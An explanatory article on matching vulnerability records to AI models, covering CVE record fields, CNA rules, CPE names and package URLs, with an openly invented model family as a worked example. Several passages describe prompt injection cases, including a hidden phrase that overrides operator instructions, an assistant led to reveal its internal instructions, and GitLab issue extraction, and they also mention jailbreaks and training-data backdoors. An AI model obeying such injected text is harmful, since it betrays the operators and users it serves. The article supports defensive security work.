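# Identifying affected AI models in vulnerability records

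## How a vulnerability record is matched to what someone runs

A vulnerability record is a public entry that describes one security flaw and lists the products that have it. People who run software use these records to find out whether they need to fix something. They usually use a scanner, a program that lists the installed software and looks up each item. Software engineers designed this method for packages with fixed names and numbered releases. It works poorly for AI models because a provider can change a model without changing its name, and anyone can download an open model, alter it and publish the result under a new name. It can then be hard to tell whether the copy that a hospital or bank runs has a known flaw.

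The best-known records come from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international program that gives each publicly disclosed flaw one identifier, so that vendors, researchers and customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) write most of the records. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), these organisations may assign CVE IDs and publish CVE records within an agreed scope. Many CNAs are software makers that cover their own products, but others include open-source foundations, security researchers, national response teams and bug bounty companies. The CNA whose scope fits best has the first chance to assign an ID, and it has 72 hours to publish the record after making the ID public. The records go into the public CVE List, which the CVE Program updates about every seven minutes.

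Each record is a file in JSON, a text format made of named fields. The CNA fills in the main part, and other organisations can add their own. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for instance, adds data on whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, and sometimes supplies product identifiers that the CNA left out.

### What a record has to contain

The current rules for CNAs, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. They use MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations. Under rule 5.1.3, a record MUST identify at least one affected product, using information such as the supplier's name, the product's name, versions and dates. Under rule 5.1.4, at least one product MUST have the status "affected" or "unknown". The other two rules on naming products recommend giving enough detail to distinguish the flaw from others, down to components or single functions if needed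 (5.1.2), and listing the fixed versions (5.1.5).

A CNA that knows of one affected product and lists it has met both obligations, even if forty other products share the flaw. A product's absence from a record is therefore weak evidence that the product is safe, since it may only mean that nobody checked. This matters much more for a model that strangers have copied and modified than for a library with one group of maintainers.

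### The affected entry

The affected entry in a record names a product and its versions in structured form. The CVE Program's *CVE JSON record format* requires either a vendor and a product, or the web address of a package collection and the package's name there. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is one such collection. CNAs can add other identifiers, including CPE names and, since October 2025, package URLs.

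A CNA can list versions as single releases or as ranges. A range has a starting version (by convention, 0 stands for the earliest) and an upper limit, which goes in either `lessThan`, which excludes the limit, or `lessThanOrEqual`, which includes it. A range also needs a version type, because software cannot compare two version numbers without knowing how the maintainers order their versions. A program that sorts them as plain text puts 2.10.0 before 2.6.0, because the character 1 precedes 6, while one that follows Python's rules puts 2.10.0 after 2.6.0, because 10 is greater than 6. The format's examples of version types include `python`, `rpm` for certain Linux packages, and `git` for ranges of commits in a code history.

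Every listed version or range has the status "affected", "unaffected" or "unknown". "Unknown" can mean that nobody has investigated the version or that the vendor has not disclosed its status. A separate field sets the default status for all versions the CNA did not list. If the CNA omits that field, the default is "unknown".

The CVE Program also publishes the procedure for reading these fields. Given an installed version *v*, a program goes through the listed items in order:

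1. If the item is a single version and equals *v*, the program returns that item's status.
2. If the item is a range and *version* ≤ *v* < *lessThan* (or *v* ≤ *lessThanOrEqual*), the program returns the range's status. A CNA can record changes of status partway through a range, and the latest change at or before *v* then takes precedence.
3. If no item fits, the program returns the default status.

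### CVE-2025-32434, step by step

PyTorch is an open-source Python library for building and running neural networks. Its function `torch.load` reads a saved model from a file. These files can contain executable code as well as the model's numbers, so the function has a setting, `weights_only=True`, meant to load only plain data. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, the setting failed, and an attacker who got someone to load a crafted file could run commands on that person's machine. The maintainers fixed this in version 2.6.0. The entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025), lists the code-hosting company GitHub as the CNA. GitHub published the record on 18 April 2025 and scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

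GCVE (2025), a public database that copies the CVE List, reproduces the record in full. The affected entry lists `pytorch` as both the vendor and the product, and has one version item, with the status "affected" and the version `< 2.6.0`.

A person can see that "< 2.6.0" includes 2.5.1, but a program that followed the official procedure exactly would not. GitHub wrote the range as text in the field for a single version, and left out the upper limit, the version type and the default status. The text "2.5.1" does not equal "< 2.6.0", so the first test fails. There is no range to check and a missing default counts as "unknown", so the program would return "unknown" for a release that GitHub's own description includes among the vulnerable ones. The entry is still valid, because the format accepts any text of up to 1,024 characters as a version. If GitHub had entered a start of 0, a `lessThan`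 of 2.6.0 and the type `python`, the same procedure would have returned "affected".

In practice scanners get round the problem because they often draw on other databases, whose editors have put the range into a usable form. One of these is OSV, which collects flaws in open-source software. For OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the database's software took GitHub's text together with NVD's range and derived a structured version: introduced at 0, fixed at 2.6.0. OSV also carries GitHub's separate advisory on the flaw, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, which has a structured range of its own. Linux distributions keep track of their own packages, as in Debian's *CVE-2025-32434*. The four databases agree on the flaw, but they do not agree on what to call the product:

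| Where the entry appears | Name of the product | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE record, as copied by GCVE | vendor `pytorch`, product `pytorch` | the text `< 2.6.0`, affected |
| NVD, as copied by GCVE | vendor `linuxfoundation`, product `pytorch` | everything below 2.6.0, affected |
| GitHub's advisory, from OSV | PyPI package `torch` | introduced at 0, fixed at 2.6.0 |
| Debian | source package `pytorch` | 1.13.1+dfsg-4 vulnerable, 2.6.0+dfsg-7 fixed |

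Now suppose that a server has PyTorch 2.5.1 from PyPI, and its administrator runs Grype, an open-source scanner from the company Anchore. The sequence of a scan, as set out in Anchore's *Grype*, goes like this:

1. Grype loads an inventory of the server's software, or makes one with a companion tool called Syft. One line of it is a Python package, `torch`, version 2.5.1.
2. Grype picks a source of vulnerability data by package type. For Python packages, according to Anchore's *Supported package ecosystems*, it uses GitHub's advisories. For a Debian package it would use Debian's own data.
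3. It searches those advisories for the PyPI name `torch` and finds the one for this flaw.
4. It compares versions by Python's rules. Since 0 ≤ 2.5.1 < 2.6.0, the installed version is inside the range.
5. It looks for exceptions: a database record that lists this version as not affected, an ignore rule that the administrator wrote, or a VEX statement, in which a supplier can declare that a product is not affected and why. Here there are none.
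6. It reports that `torch` 2.5.1 is affected and that 2.6.0 has the fix.

If the administrator had installed 2.6.0, the fourth step would have failed and Grype would have reported no match for this flaw. But 2.6.0 also has a second flaw in the same `weights_only` loading. GitHub published the record for it, CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), the following January, and the maintainers did not fix it until 2.10.0.

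The second flaw also shows that matching depends on the package name. In OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), last modified in early February 2026, GitHub's advisory gives the PyPI name as `pytorch` and lists only releases 0.1.2 and 1.0.2 as affected. GitHub's advisory on the first flaw gives the name as `torch`. A scanner that searched only the later advisory for `torch` would have found nothing, however old the installed copy was.

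Grype can also report flaws that a package does not have. When a package has no dedicated source of advisories, Grype falls back on CPE names and NVD, and those names often do not distinguish one collection of packages from another. Anchore gives the example of `docker`, a small Python library that communicates with the Docker container software. It can match flaws in Docker itself because the two have similar CPE names. Grype also uses this less reliable method for packages from Conda, another common way to install Python software.

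### Models, and an invented family of three

Grype only had to find the PyTorch library, not a model, because the flaw was in the library that opens the file. To match a flaw in a model itself, a scanner would have to identify the model, but Anchore's list of package types doesn't include model weights.

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. The model consists of these weights and an architecture, which is the plan for combining them with an input. A *base model* is a model that a developer trained from scratch on broad data and others use as a starting point. A *fine-tune* is an existing model trained further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples, which changes its weights. An *adapter* is a small separate file of extra weights that the user loads on top of a model to get a similar effect without changing the model's own weights.

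*Quantization* stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. It changes the files and slightly changes the model's behaviour. A *merge* combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. A model made from another in one of these ways is a derivative, and the original model is its parent. A merge has more than one parent, so a model's lineage can be a branching graph as well as a chain.

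All of that assumes the user has the files. A *hosted model* is available to the user only through a provider's service, without holding the weights. Providers use two kinds of name for hosted models: an *alias*, which the provider can point at new weights at any time, and a *snapshot*, which is meant to stay with one release.

The following family of models is invented, as are the people and companies behind it. It serves as the worked example throughout.

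| Invented model | Invented maker | Origin | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quillow-8B | Quillow Labs | Base model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each | 16 GB |
| Quillow-8B-Support | Tarnside, a help-desk company | Fine-tune of Quillow-8B on customer-service conversations | 16 GB |
| Quillow-8B-Support-4bit | A volunteer with the username pell | 4-bit quantization of Tarnside's fine-tune | about 4 GB |

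Suppose a researcher finds that a certain phrase, hidden in a document, makes the invented model Quillow-8B ignore its operator's instructions. A CNA publishes a record of the flaw with Quillow Labs as the vendor and Quillow-8B as the product. A clinic runs pell's 4-bit file on an office computer. The clinic may never have heard of Quillow Labs, which may not know of pell either.

### What matching takes for granted

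The PyTorch match worked because of three conditions that the clinic cannot count on.

Matching depends first on a stable name. Grype could find the right advisory because `torch` on PyPI refers to the same package on every machine. But a model's name can stay the same while its provider replaces the weights, and a derivative's name may not identify the model it came from.

Matching also requires versions that follow a clear order. PyTorch's maintainers number their releases in sequence and normally carry each fix forward, so a single limit, 2.6.0, can separate the vulnerable releases from the repaired ones. The fictional Quillow-8B-Support is neither an earlier nor a later release of Quillow-8B, so a range of Quillow-8B versions can't show whether Quillow-8B-Support is affected.

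Finally, the scanner can look up only the components listed in the inventory. The clinic's inventory may list a 4 GB file and the program that runs it, but it won't list Quillow-8B unless pell or someone else recorded where the weights came from.

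## Whether a model can be listed as the affected product

The invented record in the clinic's case lists a model, Quillow-8B, as the affected product. The product a CNA lists determines who hears about the flaw, and this CNA could have listed the framework or the application instead. The framework is the library or program that reads the weights and runs the model, such as PyTorch. The application is the program around the model that people use.

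In the same invented example, suppose Tarnside sells a help-desk program, Tarnside Desk, which passes customers' emails to Quillow-8B-Support. Tarnside Desk and the clinic both run their models with Wickload, an open-source framework. The flaw is still the hidden phrase that overrides the operator's instructions.

| Affected product (all invented) | Who gets an alert | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
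| Quillow-8B | People whose inventory lists Quillow-8B by name | Tarnside's customers and the clinic hear nothing, because their inventories list a derivative or just a file |
| Wickload, all versions | Everyone who has Wickload, including the clinic | People who run unrelated models get a false alarm, and no update to Wickload removes the flaw |
| Tarnside Desk, below 4.2 | Tarnside's customers | The clinic hears nothing, and neither does anyone who built their own program on Quillow-8B |

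Only the last choice gives people something to install, assuming that Tarnside adds a filter for suspicious emails in version 4.2.

Real records of prompt injection, the trick of hiding instructions in text that a language model will read, can follow the same pattern. One, reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, concerns a flaw in GitLab, a code-hosting platform, that could let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. It lists the affected product as GitLab, in versions from 16.0 to before 17.6.5, from 17.7 to before 17.7.4, and from 17.8 to before 17.8.2. A GitLab administrator can act on that, but it doesn't help someone who uses the same language model in another program. A later record, from CIRCL (2026), also lists an application, OpsTree's REMS up to version 1.0.0, whose assistant could be told to reveal its internal instructions.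 Both records classify the flaw as a failure to neutralise input before it goes into a prompt, which puts the fault in the application's code.

### NVIDIA's argument against CVE IDs for models

The chip maker NVIDIA thinks that CNAs should nearly always choose this way. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts most of the CVE IDs that people propose for models into three categories:

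- Flaws in the software around the model, such as insecure session handling or a bug in a framework. The ID belongs to that software. The PyTorch flaw fits here.
- Supply chain problems, such as tampered weights, poisoned training data or a compromised repository. NVIDIA would leave these to supply chain security, for instance checks on where data came from and whether files are authentic.
- Statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data, bias, or giving wrong answers to inputs that an attacker has crafted. NVIDIA considers these inherent properties of models, which fall outside CVE's definition of a vulnerability and which application designers have to mitigate.

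NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input such as a website's search box and extracts data one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the website for passing on the attacker's text without cleaning it. By the same reasoning, a model that responds badly to a malicious prompt is only doing inference, and the application should have restricted access or detected the attack.

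NVIDIA proposes deciding whether a model should get an ID by asking whether it has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA's answer to both questions is almost always no, because anyone with unrestricted access to any model can try to copy it, extract its training data or mislead it, and an ID would only restate this.

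This is persuasive for attacks that work on every model, but less so for the invented Quillow flaw. If the hidden phrase works on Quillow-8B and not on its competitors, the answer to the second question is yes, and people could use a record to find out which model to replace. The answer to the first question depends on what Quillow Labs promised. NVIDIA summarises CVE policy as requiring a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability, but the definition in the CVE Program's rules also covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A developer who advertises that a model follows its operator's instructions over those in any document has arguably set such a policy.

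The database comparison also has a weak point. A web developer can send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text, and the developer has no equally dependable way to keep them apart. Application developers can't apply some remedies themselves. For leaks of training data, NVIDIA suggests differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can influence a result. In machine learning, this usually means adding noise during training, which only the model's maker can do.

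### What the CNA rules allow

A CNA can't adopt NVIDIA's position as a blanket policy. Under rule 4.2.3, CNAs MUST NOT treat the type of technology as the sole basis for deciding on an ID, and the rule's examples include artificial intelligence and machine learning. Art Manion, a member of the CVE Board, presented this approach to CNAs in October 2024, and the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024) call it "technology-neutral assignments". But the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) record that a CNA "still has discretion about what to assign for". A CNA breaks the rule if it refuses an ID only because the product is a model, but it may refuse because the fault lies in the application, which is the kind of reason NVIDIA mostly gives.

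Some of the other rules support NVIDIA's position. Under rule 4.1.6, a way to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique SHOULD NOT count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A CNA could reasonably apply this rule to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

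Other rules favor assigning an ID. Rule 4.2.7 recommends assigning CVE IDs whether or not a fix exists, although NVIDIA reserves them for "discrete, fixable weaknesses". Rule 4.4.3 recommends that a CNA assign an ID if it can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort. Under rule 4.1.1, CNAs SHOULD agree when a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability. So if the invented Quillow Labs declared the hidden phrase a vulnerability in Quillow-8B, other CNAs would have little ground to object.

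One CNA's refusal isn't always final. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 7 January describe a dispute in which a vendor's CNA did not at first regard a reported issue as a vulnerability. A second CNA took up the researcher's case and eventually published the record. The minutes don't identify the parties or the product, but the same could happen with a model.

NVIDIA and the rules come closest to agreeing on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, for example by poisoning its training data, and that a chosen trigger activates. NVIDIA accepts that deliberately backdoored weights may deserve a CVE ID because they are a distinct, trackable artifact, but adds that supply chain controls are often the better answer. This position is slightly at odds with NVIDIA's second category, which excludes tampered weights, but it agrees with rule 4.1.8,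 under which a product that someone has modified to become malicious MAY count as a vulnerability.

If an attacker replaced the weights of the fictional model Quillow-8B with a backdoored copy, a CNA could assign a CVE ID. But Rule 4.1.7 excludes general-purpose malicious code, which might cover a model built to do harm from the start. Rule 4.2.18 excludes vulnerabilities deliberately inserted for education or research, so a backdoored model that a university published as a demonstration would not qualify.

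### The unpublished playbook

The CVE Program has been working on more specific guidance since 2024. That August, its board members asked for the charter of an AI working group (CVE Program, 2024). The group then surveyed its members on which cases they would give an ID. The results were "surprisingly mixed", and as of 22 January 2025 the group was still working out how to distinguish models, systems, architecture and parameters (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Notes*, 2025). In May, it was circulating a draft and planning tags to mark AI-related records (CVE Program, 2025).

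By October the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products with AI in them, meant to clarify when a flaw in an AI system should get a CVE ID. It covers prompt injection and bugs in the code that loads a model from a saved file. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October, the group told the board that most issues arise in applications and not in the models themselves. This claim is milder than NVIDIA's because it is about how often flaws occur in models and allows for exceptions.

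At that meeting the board was discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The CVE Program does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. The playbook is absent from the minutes of both January meetings, including the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 January. A public forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July was about AI tools that discover flaws. For now, a CNA that receives a report about a model has only the general rules and its own judgement to rely on.

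### One ID or hundreds

If a CNA finds that a model has a vulnerability, it also has to decide how many IDs to assign. Rule 4.2.13 covers a flaw that affects several products. If the products are vulnerable because they share the vulnerable code, the CNA MUST NOT assign more than one ID. If they don't share it, or the CNA is uncertain, it SHOULD assign separate IDs.

The rule was evidently written for ordinary software. The CVE Program capitalises terms defined in its glossary, but "code" is lower case in this rule, so each CNA has to decide for itself whether shared weights count as code.

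There is a good case that they do. Weights determine what a model does with an input, much as code determines what a program does, and a derivative starts out with its parent's weights. The link is clearest for an adapter, which leaves the parent's weights unchanged. In the invented family, pell computed the 4-bit file directly from Tarnside's weights. The rule exists to give everyone one name for each flaw, and it would serve the same purpose here.

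One objection to a shared ID is that fine-tuning can change every number in the file, so nobody can point to the faulty lines in Quillow-8B and find them again in Quillow-8B-Support, as they could with a copied library. Another is that a new release of the parent model doesn't repair the child. The second objection seems weak to me, because programs that bundle a vulnerable library also each need their own update, and they still share an ID.

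Suppose the invented Quillow-8B has 300 derivatives. If weights count as code, one ID covers the whole family, and anyone who knows that a model descends from Quillow-8B can look up that ID. But the CNA can satisfy the rules by listing Quillow-8B alone, and somebody would have to find all 300 derivatives to make the record complete. When the board was planning a pilot for downstream suppliers, the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* noted that the CVE format had no fields for passing a flaw's status from an upstream product to those built on it. In the pilot, as the CVE Program described it in January 2026, downstream suppliers add their own status to an upstream record. Tarnside might do that, but a volunteer like pell probably wouldn't.

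If weights don't count as code, the CNA should assign a separate ID to each derivative it knows to be vulnerable, up to 301 in all. A scanner could then match the clinic's model by its own name, if the inventory included that name. But each record needs a description and a public reference, and someone has to test each model. Readers would also see what looked like hundreds of unrelated flaws.

The CNA rules give conflicting advice when a CNA can't decide whether to assign one ID or several. Rule 4.2.13 recommends different IDs when it is unclear whether products share vulnerable code, while rule 4.2.12 recommends a single ID when it is unclear whether two issues are independently fixable. A flaw found in both a parent model and its child could fall under either rule.

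Rule 4.2.14 covers a product that is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality, as Tarnside Desk uses a model. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, the CNA MUST assign an ID to each known vulnerable implementation. If there isn't, it MUST assign a single ID. If the CNA is uncertain, it SHOULD assign separate IDs.

Developers can use a database securely, so each website that uses one carelessly gets its own ID. NVIDIA treats models the same way, and the GitLab and REMS records fit that view. But if no application can use Quillow-8B securely, the rule calls for a single ID, and the model is the natural product to list. An ID would be useful for a phrase that works only on Quillow-8B and its derivatives, though not, as NVIDIA points out, for the general fact that language models may obey instructions in a document.

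### AI flaws in the CVE List so far

AI-related records of any kind are rare. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents that sorted about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: unrelated to AI, traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI. One part of the system proposes a label and another criticises it. The system then matched the adversarial group to a list of attack types from the US standards institute NIST.

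| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related | 1.57% | 2,010 |

The proportions support the working group's view that most reported problems lie in the surrounding software. Maugeri sorted records by type of flaw, so the proportions don't show how many records list a model. For example, a prompt injection record can count as adversarial and still list only an application. The small shares also make the counts sensitive to classification errors. If the system had wrongly put 0.5% of the unrelated records in the adversarial group, about 630 of the records in that group would be errors. Maugeri found more disclosures of adversarial flaws from 2024 onwards. He recommends that future studies also use full advisories, which contain more detail than the records.

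Two older cases show how CNAs have treated flaws that involve a model's behaviour. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) identifies CVE-2019-20634 as the first CVE ID for a problem caused by a machine learning model. The security company Proofpoint returned its model's exact output to outsiders, which made the model much easier to copy. Proofpoint fixed this by returning less information, which changed the service but not the weights. In the second case, researchers at Skylight Cyber found a way to get malware past a detection model from Cylance. That flaw received a public note from the coordination body CERT, but no CVE ID.

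Cattell and Ghosh argue that models need their own disclosure process. Models make mistakes by design, so a single wrong answer proves little, and there may be no clear line between a working model and an exploited one. They propose judging reports against a model card, a document in which the developer states what the model is for. The AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* describes this as the minimum change needed to reuse the CVE process, and acknowledges that it was mostly untested before parts of it were tried at a public red-teaming event.

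Other projects catalogue AI failures outside CVE. According to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is building a taxonomy of failures at different stages of a model's development. A taxonomy gives people common terms for types of failure, but matching a failure to the clinic's file would still require an identifier for the model.

### Which AI developers can assign IDs

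A model's maker is usually best placed to judge whether a flaw is real, and some of the largest developers are now CNAs. OpenAI (2025) assigns IDs for its "products and services". Its policy covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, its data or the software it distributes. Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. Callahan reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that its scope is the software, services and open-source projects it develops, maintains or distributes.

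Neither of these descriptions of scope mentions weights. A hosted model is presumably part of a service, but whether downloadable weights are "software" is much the same question as whether they are code. One record from OpenAI's own CNA, shown in NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail*, is conventional. It concerns Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, and gives 1.2025.288.15 as the fixed version.

Organizations other than a model's developer may also create records about it. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI models, announced in *Underscoring commitment to elevating Security for AI standards* (2023) that it had become a CNA. The CVE Program has also designed a six-month pilot, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, for leading AI labs that want to assign IDs to flaws they discover in other suppliers' products. A lab may not assign an ID if the supplier is a CNA. Otherwise,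 it may assign one after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

The pilot also requires the lab to identify the product by pointing to a repository or a download. For the invented Quillow-8B, that would be the page where people download its weights, but a hosted model has no such page.

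## Names, package URLs and file digests for downloadable models

A person can tell which model a record is about from a download page, but a scanner compares strings of text, so the person who writes the record and the person who keeps the inventory must independently arrive at the same string. For a downloadable model, they can use three kinds of string. A CPE name describes a product by its maker, name and version. A package URL identifies where a model comes from. A digest is a short value that anyone can compute from the bytes of a file.

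### CPE names

Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) is the traditional scheme, and NVD uses it to connect records with products. The current naming specification from NIST, which runs NVD, is version 2.3. A name starts with `cpe:2.3:` and continues with eleven fields, separated by colons. GCVE has a real example in its own dictionary of CPE names, for a beta release of the AI SDK, the company Vercel's toolkit for building AI features into applications:

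`cpe:2.3:a:vercel:ai:5.1.0:beta2:*:*:*:*:*:*`

If the fictional Quillow Labs released its base model as version 1.0, the model's name could be:

`cpe:2.3:a:quillow_labs:quillow-8b:1.0:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`

| Field | Vercel's AI SDK | Quillow-8B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Part | `a` | `a` |
| Vendor | `vercel` | `quillow_labs` |
| Product | `ai` | `quillow-8b` |
| Version | `5.1.0` | `1.0` |
| Update | `beta2` | `*` |
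| Edition, language, software edition, target software, target hardware, other | `*` in all six | `*` in all six |

The first field is `a` for an application, `o` for an operating system or `h` for hardware. There is no letter for a model, so Quillow-8B has to be classed as an application. An asterisk means that the field can have any value or that nobody specified one. A hyphen means that the field doesn't apply, according to the software company FOSSA.

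Most of the trouble comes from the vendor and product fields, because people can reasonably disagree about what belongs there, as GitHub and NVD did over PyTorch's vendor. Derivatives make this worse. For pell's invented 4-bit file, one person could enter `pell` as the vendor and `quillow-8b-support-4bit` as the product, while another could enter `tarnside` and `quillow-8b-support` and put `4bit` in the software edition field. Both names would be well formed, but a scanner that compared them would find no match.

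A central dictionary is supposed to prevent this. NIST publishes and maintains the authoritative list of names, according to MITRE's *Common Platform Enumeration*. But Brinker explains in *Supporting Package URLs in CVE*, a proposal to the CVE Program, that NIST must first add an entry for any vendor or product that isn't in the dictionary. Anyone can request one, but NIST sometimes responds slowly because it lacks resources. Brinker adds that the dictionary covers open-source projects less well than commercial products, and that a CPE name can't express that a flaw depends on one file or module.

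CNAs could do more of this work themselves. According to a commentary on Energy Central, an industry website, they are very reluctant to, because whoever creates a name has to choose the vendor, product and version from many possible values for each.

If nobody creates a CPE name, the CNA can still publish the record, and a person can read the vendor and product in plain text. But a scanner that matches only by CPE has nothing to compare, so it reports nothing, and its user can't tell this from a clean result.

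### NIST's 2026 change to enrichment

For years, NVD's staff filled many of these gaps through work that NIST calls enrichment. They read each new record's references and added details including severity scores and, according to NVD, CPE applicability statements, which specify the affected products by their CPE names.

NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to do this for every record. Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to records that meet one of three criteria, which The Hacker News (2026) lists:

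- The flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.
- The flaw is in software that the federal government uses.
- The flaw is in critical software as defined by Executive Order 14028, a category that includes programs with elevated privileges.

All other records still appear in NVD, but with the label "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST attributes the change to the volume of submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and was nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. NVD enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but couldn't clear a backlog that had been growing since early 2024. NIST therefore moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into the unscheduled category too.

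NIST's announcement doesn't mention AI software, so whether a flaw in an AI product is scheduled for enrichment depends on who uses the product and whether anyone has attacked it. A serious flaw in PyTorch would probably qualify, since at least one federal agency almost certainly uses it, but a flaw in a volunteer's program for running models on a laptop probably wouldn't. A record for the fictional Quillow-8B most likely wouldn't be scheduled either, so it would get a CPE name only with effort from Quillow Labs or the CNA. An expert quoted by Security Magazine warns that tools that rely on NVD's CPE strings may raise no alert even for a critical flaw.

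Users can work around this by emailing NIST to request enrichment of a particular record. According to the CVE Program, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still fills in some missing CPE names, but only for records that meet certain threat criteria. The public can also propose edits to GCVE's dictionary. All of these depend on somebody noticing the record, which is less likely for an obscure model.

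### Package URLs

A package URL (purl) needs no central dictionary, because it is built from the name a package already has on the site that distributes it. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) gives this as the reason why modern tools tend to prefer purls: software can generate them automatically. The grammar is now a standard, ECMA-427. Ecma TC54's *Package-URL specification* divides a purl into seven components:

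`scheme:type/namespace/name@version?qualifiers#subpath`

A package URL requires only a scheme (always `pkg`), a type and a name. The type is the kind of package, such as `pypi`. The namespace is often the package's owner. Qualifiers are extra details in the form `key=value`, and the subpath points to a place inside the package.

The standard calls the version "a plain and opaque string", so software cannot tell from the general grammar which of two versions is later. An older text of the specification, in OMG's *Issue 25 Resolution*, allows each type to define its own procedure for sorting versions but warns that no reliable general procedure exists.

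The Package URL project's list of types includes one for Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular site for sharing open models. The namespace is the user or organisation, the name is that of the model's repository, and the version is a commit hash. Capital letters matter in the first two. For the invented base model, the purl could be:

`pkg:huggingface/quillow-labs/Quillow-8B@4b7e19c2d05fa8361e9b7c40d2f8a65b13ce907a`

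A repository is a folder of files and their history, which the program Git keeps. Each time the owner saves a set of changes, Git stores a commit and computes a hash from the files and their history, so the hash always refers to the same files.

A branch name such as `main` doesn't identify a fixed version of a model, because it moves to the newest commit. Suppose the fictional Quillow Labs uploads its weights on Monday and replaces them on Thursday. If one company records the model as `@main` in its inventory on Tuesday and another does so on Friday, they will have the same package URL for different models. The Hugging Face package URL type specifies a commit hash, so `@main` breaks the definition, but a program that checks only the general package URL grammar would accept it.

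A purl without a version is just as ambiguous, since it fits every commit in the repository. Versionless purls are common in ordinary software. If a project accepts any release of a package below version 3, GitHub can't tell from that requirement which release is in use. *Generated SBOM files will now include a package URL* (2024) announced that GitHub's inventories would give the purl for such a package without the version. Previously, they left out the whole purl. The same thing can happen with models. Hugging Face's Python library downloads from `main` unless the developer specifies something else, so you often can't tell from the code that loads a model which commit it got.

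### Several formats in one repository

Even with a commit hash, a purl may not identify a single file. A contributor to the purl specification raised this problem in GitHub issue 275. Microsoft's repository for its language model DeBERTa-v3-base holds versions for several frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, and they all share one purl. The contributor suggested a qualifier such as `distro=pytorch`, but the type's definition in the Package URL list has no qualifier for the framework.

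Whether someone is at risk can depend on the file format they load. The PyTorch flaw CVE-2025-32434 depended on a format that can contain executable code. Hugging Face's Safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of their layout. If an attacker hid code in the PyTorch file of a repository that had both formats, people who loaded the Safetensors file would be unaffected, but their inventories would contain the same purl as those of affected users.

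A package URL could partly solve this by including a subpath that points to the file, as in `#model.safetensors`. But a large model often consists of several files, and an inventory tool that left out the subpath would produce a different string from one that included it.

Inventory tools already produce different purls for simpler packages. *SBOMproof* (2025) compared the purls that different tools wrote for the same sets of Debian packages, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items in both. The lists differed substantially, with only a minor overlap between Anchore's and Google's. Microsoft's tool, for instance, left the plus signs in `python3-magics++` unencoded, although ECMA-427 requires them to be written as `%2B`.

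### Private servers, renamed repositories and mirrors

Many companies keep their models on a private server. One common program for this is MLflow, which records training runs and stores the models they produce. In its purl type, the version is a model version number and the namespace is empty. There is no default site, so the server's address goes into a qualifier. Tarnside's invented fine-tune could be:

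`pkg:mlflow/quillow-8b-support@3?repository_url=https:%2F%2Fmlflow.tarnside.example`

Here `%2F` stands for a slash. Model version 3 comes after version 2, so a range of versions makes sense, at least within this server. But the numbers reflect only the order in which Tarnside registered its models. Tarnside could have trained version 2 from Quillow-8B and version 3 from a competitor's model. Whether a purl keeps capital letters also depends on the server. Purls for Microsoft's Azure ML keep them, while purls for Databricks have to be in lower case.

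A purl also has no component for former names. If the fictional Quillow Labs changed its account name from `quillow-labs` to `quillow-ai`, an older CVE record would keep the old name while new inventories used the new one. The site could redirect visitors from the old page, but a scanner that only compares strings would not match the two names.

If Quillow Labs deleted the repository, its purl would stop working, although downloaded copies would still run. If someone else managed to register the abandoned name, a purl without a version would lead to their files. A commit hash in the purl gives some protection, because the new repository would have a different history.

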